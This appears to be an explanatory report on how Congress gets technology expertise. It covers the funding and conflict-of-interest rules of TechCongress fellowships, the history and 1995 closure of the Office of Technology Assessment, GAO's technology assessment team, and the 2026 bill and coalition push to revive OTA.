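Federal law allows nonprofits to pay fellows in Congress, and Politico cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the basis. The fellows must follow the conduct rules for House and Senate employees. For the House, TechCongress lists the code of official conduct, the gift rule, the ban on soliciting gifts, and the limits on payment for speeches, articles and appearances. For the Senate, it refers fellows to the Senate ethics manual. Fellows may also have to file a financial disclosure statement.

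The 2023 dispute was about fellows' salaries, while gift and payment rules mostly concern what fellows might receive in addition to their salaries. Stretton wanted to keep fellows from working on any issue in which their funder had a specific policy interest. For Horizon, that could bar an AI specialist from working on AI, which would defeat the purpose of the fellowship. This restriction would be easier to apply to TechCongress, whose fellows cover many subjects and whose donors have more varied interests.

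TechCongress's own rules bar money from technology companies and other corporations, cap each donor's share of its budget, and give donors no say over selection, training or placement. It turns away applicants with narrow agendas, and Moore told Bordelon that someone who wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency was a "red flag." Each fellow also signs a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the finances of a partner or dependents. This last rule applies most directly to a fellow who comes from an AI company and still holds its shares.

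### TechCongress's money

The cap is hard to check. TechCongress now sets it at 25 percent, while a copy of the same statement on a job board, probably an older version, gives 20 percent. TechCongress also does not explain whether "budget" means income or spending, or how it counts multiyear grants.

Ford Foundation's *Techcongress Foundation* lists a grant of $615,000 for the year from October 2023, the grant with the clearest dates. Judging from TechCongress's annual totals, that was about 22 percent of its spending over those twelve months, which would exceed a 20 percent cap but not a 25 percent one. It was only 13 percent of TechCongress's 2024 income. The Knight Foundation gave $2.5 million, which TechCongress announced in 2022. If spread over five years, that would be about a fifth of TechCongress's 2023 spending each year, or about a third if spread over three.

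Other foundations gave less. Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* records $500,000 over two years from July 2023. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 over three years from 2023 and another $450,000 over 40 months from 2026. *TECHCONGRESS FOUNDATION*, a profile by the grant-data company Impala, reports a single grant of more than $1.3 million in 2024. If that grant was for one year, it was well over the cap by either measure, but it may have covered several.

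TechCongress depends on a fairly small group of donors. Private donors who each gave more than about $188,000 appear to have supplied at least $4.6 million of the $9.4 million it received from 2021 to 2023, judging by data from its 2023 tax return compiled by Siviq. That is compatible with a 25 percent cap, since several donors could share the total. TechCongress ended 2024 with $6.2 million in net assets, more than two years' spending. Those reserves may protect its independence better than the cap does, because it could lose its largest donor and still pay the next class.

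None of the grants described here came from a corporation, so the ban on corporate money appears to hold. The ban would have excluded the five companies that paid for AAAS's fellows, but not Moskovitz, whose donations come from his personal fortune. TechCongress's own first backer was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, though Moore says it has since ended its ties to technology money. Cause IQ's *Techcongress Foundation* also lists $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for individual donors, without identifying whose money it was. The public register that Moore proposed to Congress in 2021 would have required disclosure of the original source of funding for TechCongress as well as for Horizon.

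TechCongress relies on the cap and its preference for generalists to limit the influence of a wealthy individual with a cause. The AI Safety Fellowship departed from that preference less than a year after Moore told Bordelon that TechCongress avoided fellowships centered on one technology. The fellowship was small and outside Congress, but it was also the program for which naming the donor would have been most useful.

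The funding rules also don't satisfy people who distrust the foundations themselves. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on a conservative watchdog site, questions whether TechCongress is nonpartisan, given that a former Democratic staffer runs it and the Ford Foundation and New America helped to launch it. Placing fellows equally with the two parties is a reasonable answer to concerns about the fellows' work, but it doesn't address concerns about the donors.

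### The dispute in 2026

The criticism has continued, but Horizon has kept growing and AAAS has kept its AI cohort. Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports critics' complaints that technology fellowships too often have links to the industry. It also suggests that offices without fellows would rely on lobbyists. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in the previous year, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. TechCongress's entire program cost $2.9 million in 2024. Comparing spending slightly understates the fellowships' access, since a fellow works inside the office and a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting.

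The Foundation for American Innovation has instead offered an AI policy fellowship to conservative staffers who already work in Congress or the administration. This means no outside donor pays their salaries, though an outside group still decides what they learn. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, which offers trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

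Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, complained in 2023 that fellows leave just as they become useful. Moore agreed that money was a problem and said that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. In 2026 Kosar still thought the fellowships did more good than harm, but he asked why Congress relied on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

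## GAO's technology team and the campaigns to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a support agency with its own experts, who studied what a technology could do, its likely effects, and the choices it left for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) traces the idea to Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, and Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican. Federal research spending was rising in the 1960s, and Mosher thought Congress was "outmanned and outgunned." The committees overseeing that spending relied on expert witnesses from the same agencies that would spend the money.

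### How OTA worked

A board of twelve members of Congress governed OTA, six from each chamber, split evenly between the parties. Committee chairs requested studies, and the board decided which to approve. For each study, OTA brought together a panel of experts and stakeholders who disagreed with each other. Its staff then set out policy options without recommending one.

OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress used some of this work directly in writing legislation. During the Clean Air Act debates of the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and ran models to show the House and Senate committees what different provisions would do, according to Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan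 Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

OTA took most of a decade to earn this kind of trust. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped hiring staff and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and OTA refused.

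### Why Congress closed it

House and Senate negotiators agreed to abolish OTA on July 27, 1995, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. OTA cost about $22 million a year, or $45 million in today's money. President Clinton called the spending bill "a disciplined bill" and vetoed it only because he didn't think Congress should fund itself before the rest of the government. An identical bill later became law.

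Max Moran (2026) blames ideology for OTA's closure in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an article for the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*. He argues that OTA was a resounding success, that this infuriated conservatives, and that Speaker Newt Gingrich shut it to the benefit of private industry. The engineer Granger Morgan, in an article from CSRL (2025), a group that campaigns for OTA's return, thinks OTA got into trouble partly because of its prominent work on "Star Wars," President Reagan's missile defense program.

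Goldman's less flattering explanation is that too few members used OTA. She thinks it was credible and fair but never made itself useful enough to most of Congress. It served committee leaders, who received the full reports, while other members got summaries. Critics at the time also complained that OTA was slow, served a narrow group, and duplicated other bodies' work.

The two explanations fit together fairly well. Gingrich's drive to shrink Congress explains why the cut came in 1995, but not why OTA closed while GAO and CRS, which also lost many of their staff after 1994, survived. GAO and CRS had far more users. OTA mainly served committee chairs, which left it vulnerable when the new Speaker took power away from committees. The missile defense paper probably made enemies, but OTA lasted another eleven years after refusing to withdraw it.

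### GAO builds a technology team

Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, but from 2002 it directed GAO to do more technology assessment. GAO had produced 16 assessments by 2019, when it set up a separate team for the work, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), with 49 staff.

The team grew quickly. GAO (2022) counted 129 staff by July 2022, and Kornberg and Kinsella give 157 for August 2023. In March 2025 GAO projected 175 for that year, including 41 people with doctorates.

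STAA's technology assessments resemble OTA's reports. They explain a technology and offer policy options. The team also consults outside experts, including 280 for 19 of the assessments it had done by 2022. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, lists 44 assessments since 2019, some still unfinished (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight have AI in the title. Three of those cover generative AI's commercial development, the techniques and data behind it, and its effects on people and the environment. GAO published the last of the three in 2025.

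STAA also gives congressional staff two-page "Spotlights" on single technologies, and GAO holds a weekly information session on science and technology in a House office building. Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, described building oversight dashboards and experimental prototypes for Congress and training its staff on blockchain.

STAA's current size is unclear. GAO made its projection of 175 before its budget tightened. In 2025, according to Roll Call, House lawmakers tried to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to require congressional approval before it could sue for the release of money the administration was withholding. They failed, but GAO's appropriation stayed at $811.9 million for 2026 while its costs rose. GAO has asked for $860 million for 2027, which would still leave it with 10.2 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024.

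Brown's testimony doesn't give a separate budget for STAA. GAO's staff costs average about $221,000 a person in 2026, so a team of 175 would cost about $39 million before overheads, not far below what OTA cost in today's money. If STAA is close to its projected size, Congress has already restored much of OTA's spending, and the argument is mostly about what kind of office the money should fund.

### Can STAA replace OTA?

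GAO thinks it can meet "almost any congressional S&T need." Kevin Kosar, the American Enterprise Institute scholar who asked why Congress doesn't hire its own experts, told Transformer that GAO's technology team, STAA, was "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. Both have a stake in whether STAA is enough, since GAO wants a bigger budget and Kosar has campaigned to bring OTA back.

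In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration took a position closer to GAO's in a review Congress had requested of whether it needed a separate science and technology agency. The academy favored strengthening existing bodies and adding a new science adviser, although it thought an agency like OTA would be a strong mechanism (Thomas, 2019). It said it had not evaluated bringing back OTA because Congress had been building up GAO since 2002. Michael McCord, who co-wrote the study, also said that Congress had never found a consensus for reinstating OTA (Office of Rep. Sean Casten, 2019). The study is therefore weak evidence against OTA, because Congress had asked what it needed and the academy based its answer partly on the lack of political support.

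The case against relying on GAO is partly cultural, because congressional staffers told the Belfer Center that they thought of its people as auditors. They said this in 2019, the year STAA began, so their view may be out of date. But the academy also found a shortage of "medium-term" studies, longer than a quick briefing but shorter than a full assessment, and of experts whom staff could consult informally. STAA's two-page Spotlights and long assessments leave much of that need unmet.

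Kornberg and Kinsella proposed a hub within GAO's STAA that would collect research and introduce congressional staff to outside experts, after checking them for conflicts of interest. In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a policy paper from Harvard's Ash Center, Zach Graves instead favors keeping STAA and reviving OTA so that each can specialize. Graves, who now heads the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a new OTA would have to change to serve ordinary members as well as committees, because committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

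Neither a technology team inside GAO nor a separate office is safe. The GAO team can suffer because of disputes unrelated to technology, such as the one over withheld funds in the 2025 budget fight. A separate office would avoid that, but it would be small and easy to cut, as OTA was.

### The revival attempts and H.R. 10946

Supporters have mostly tried to restart OTA by asking Congress to fund it, since the law that created it is still in force. The House rejected an attempt in 2018. In 2019, after taking the House, Democrats proposed $6 million (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House passed the funding, but the final spending law left it out. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, was still asking for the same amount in May 2025, in a letter signed by 34 representatives, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*.

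On October 29, 2026, Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, which would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. His co-sponsors are three Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sean Casten and Bill Foster of Illinois, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Obernolte's support is particularly useful because he also co-wrote a draft law, nearly 270 pages long, to govern the most advanced AI models.

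Casten made a good short argument for the bill in a press release from Rep. Don Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). He is confident he can judge energy technologies but wouldn't claim the same for cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Even a member with technical expertise needs help with most technical subjects.

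According to K. Sophie Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, the proposed office would report on emerging trends of national importance and answer questions within two weeks. It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could serve on its staff for up to a year.

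The two-week deadline responds to the old complaint that OTA was too slow. It also makes the office more like CRS, which already answers members' questions quickly. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that the new office would differ from CRS because it would concentrate on technology and also produce long assessments. That is a real difference, but a small office might struggle to produce both quick answers and long assessments. Urgent questions from members would tend to push aside the kind of longer study that made OTA's reputation.

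The bill specifies no funding, so it is unclear how small the office would be. The last request was for $6 million, which would pay for about 27 people at GAO's average staff cost. Graves estimates that a modern equivalent of OTA would need closer to $100 million a year.

The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and no committee appears to have acted on it by early December. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), dated November 19, supporters including Graves, Kosar and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart OTA under the existing law. They suggested that Congress could provide the money as early as December, when a temporary spending law expires, and work on the bill's reforms separately. The money would cover the first hires and office space, and the restarted OTA would advise Congress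 on how to update OTA's powers.

Reviving the office under the old law is faster, but it would bring back the old design, including the twelve-member board and the focus on committees, before anyone had fixed the problem Goldman describes. The change of control in the House may help, since four of the five sponsors will be in the majority, although a Democratic House also backed the 2019 attempt. Anna Lenhart, the former TechCongress fellow, notes that Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, published a list of priorities with no plan to rebuild Congress's capacity.

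### Where TechCongress fits

TechCongress has long presented itself as partly making up for the absence of OTA. Its post *GAO creates new team to 'enhance and expand' science and technology work* republishes an article that describes the TechCongress fellowship as one of several outside efforts to "fill the void."

TechCongress does not seem to have taken a formal position on OTA, but after the 2018 attempt failed, Moore called it "a missed opportunity." TechCongress put the quotation on its website under the title *FCW quotes our Founder Travis Moore’s on Congress’ failure*. So Moore wanted OTA back even though its return might have made his own program look less necessary. TechCongress promises equal numbers of fellows to each party, which gives it good reason not to campaign for a bill, even a bipartisan one.

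A fellow can privately advise one office on how to win an argument, while an agency has to write for members who disagree with each other. Kornberg and Kinsella cite research in which Democratic and Republican staffers both trusted the support agencies, and even the most ideological staffers trusted the agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their views. A fellow in a Democratic office is unlikely to get that kind of trust from Republicans.

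The fellow has the advantage when time is short or when the office needs someone to apply general information to a particular bill. But the fellow also needs sources. The TechCongress fellow who covers seven subjects for Representative Matt Van Epps can't be an expert in all of them, and a GAO assessment is a sensible place to start. More fellows and a good technology agency would therefore make each other more useful.

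Competition for recruits is more likely. Under H.R. 10946, an engineer could take a year's leave from a company to work for Congress as a whole, which sounds much like a fellowship in a support agency. Someone who dislikes partisan work might well prefer this to TechCongress. Such posts would also raise the conflict-of-interest questions that came up over the AAAS fellows, especially if an engineer on leave from an AI company answered members' questions about AI.

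### Do free experts weaken the case for paid ones?

Kosar's question about hiring suggests he worries that experts provided for free let Congress avoid paying for its own, but he particularly likes fellowships that lead skilled people to stay in government.

For Congress as a whole, the history gives this worry little support. Other institutions have weakened the case for OTA much more clearly than fellowships have. AAAS fellows and OTA worked alongside each other for more than two decades. Critics who argued in 1995 that others could do OTA's job proposed bodies such as GAO, CRS, the National Academies and universities. The National Academy of Public Administration later gave GAO's growth as its reason for not evaluating OTA's return.

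Kosar also has a simpler explanation for why Congress doesn't pay. It could fund its support agencies as much as it liked, but voters tend to think it already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. They would be just as reluctant without TechCongress, whose 15 fellows are too few to make anyone think the problem is solved.

Supporters of fellowships can reply that fellows create demand for expertise and that some become permanent staff. Lenhart, for example, worked in Congress until 2023 and now argues for rebuilding the committee staffs. Without enough specialists, she writes, an investigation amounts to little more than a letter, a press release and a hearing designed for TikTok, and lobbyists heavily influence or even write the bills. Her remedy differs from a new OTA because committee staff question the companies and draft the law, while an agency can explain how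 a technology works.

Graves told Harsha in *Convincing Congress to Remove its Tech Policy Blinders* that a new technology office is necessary but not sufficient, because Congress also needs more expert staff in committees, personal offices and CRS. The coalition letter likewise asks for substantially more funding for all of these.

If Goldman is right that OTA closed because too few people used it, fellows could be especially valuable to a new office in its first years, because they know what to ask and can show colleagues how to use the answers. This theory is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked whether offices with fellows make more use of GAO. GAO could find out, since it recorded more than 640 requests for technical assistance from members in fiscal 2025.

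The harder step is getting members who like having a fellow to vote for permanent funding. Senator Martin Heinrich, who has hosted fellows from both Horizon and AAAS, was well placed to do so in 2026 as the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that handles Congress's own budget, including any money for OTA.
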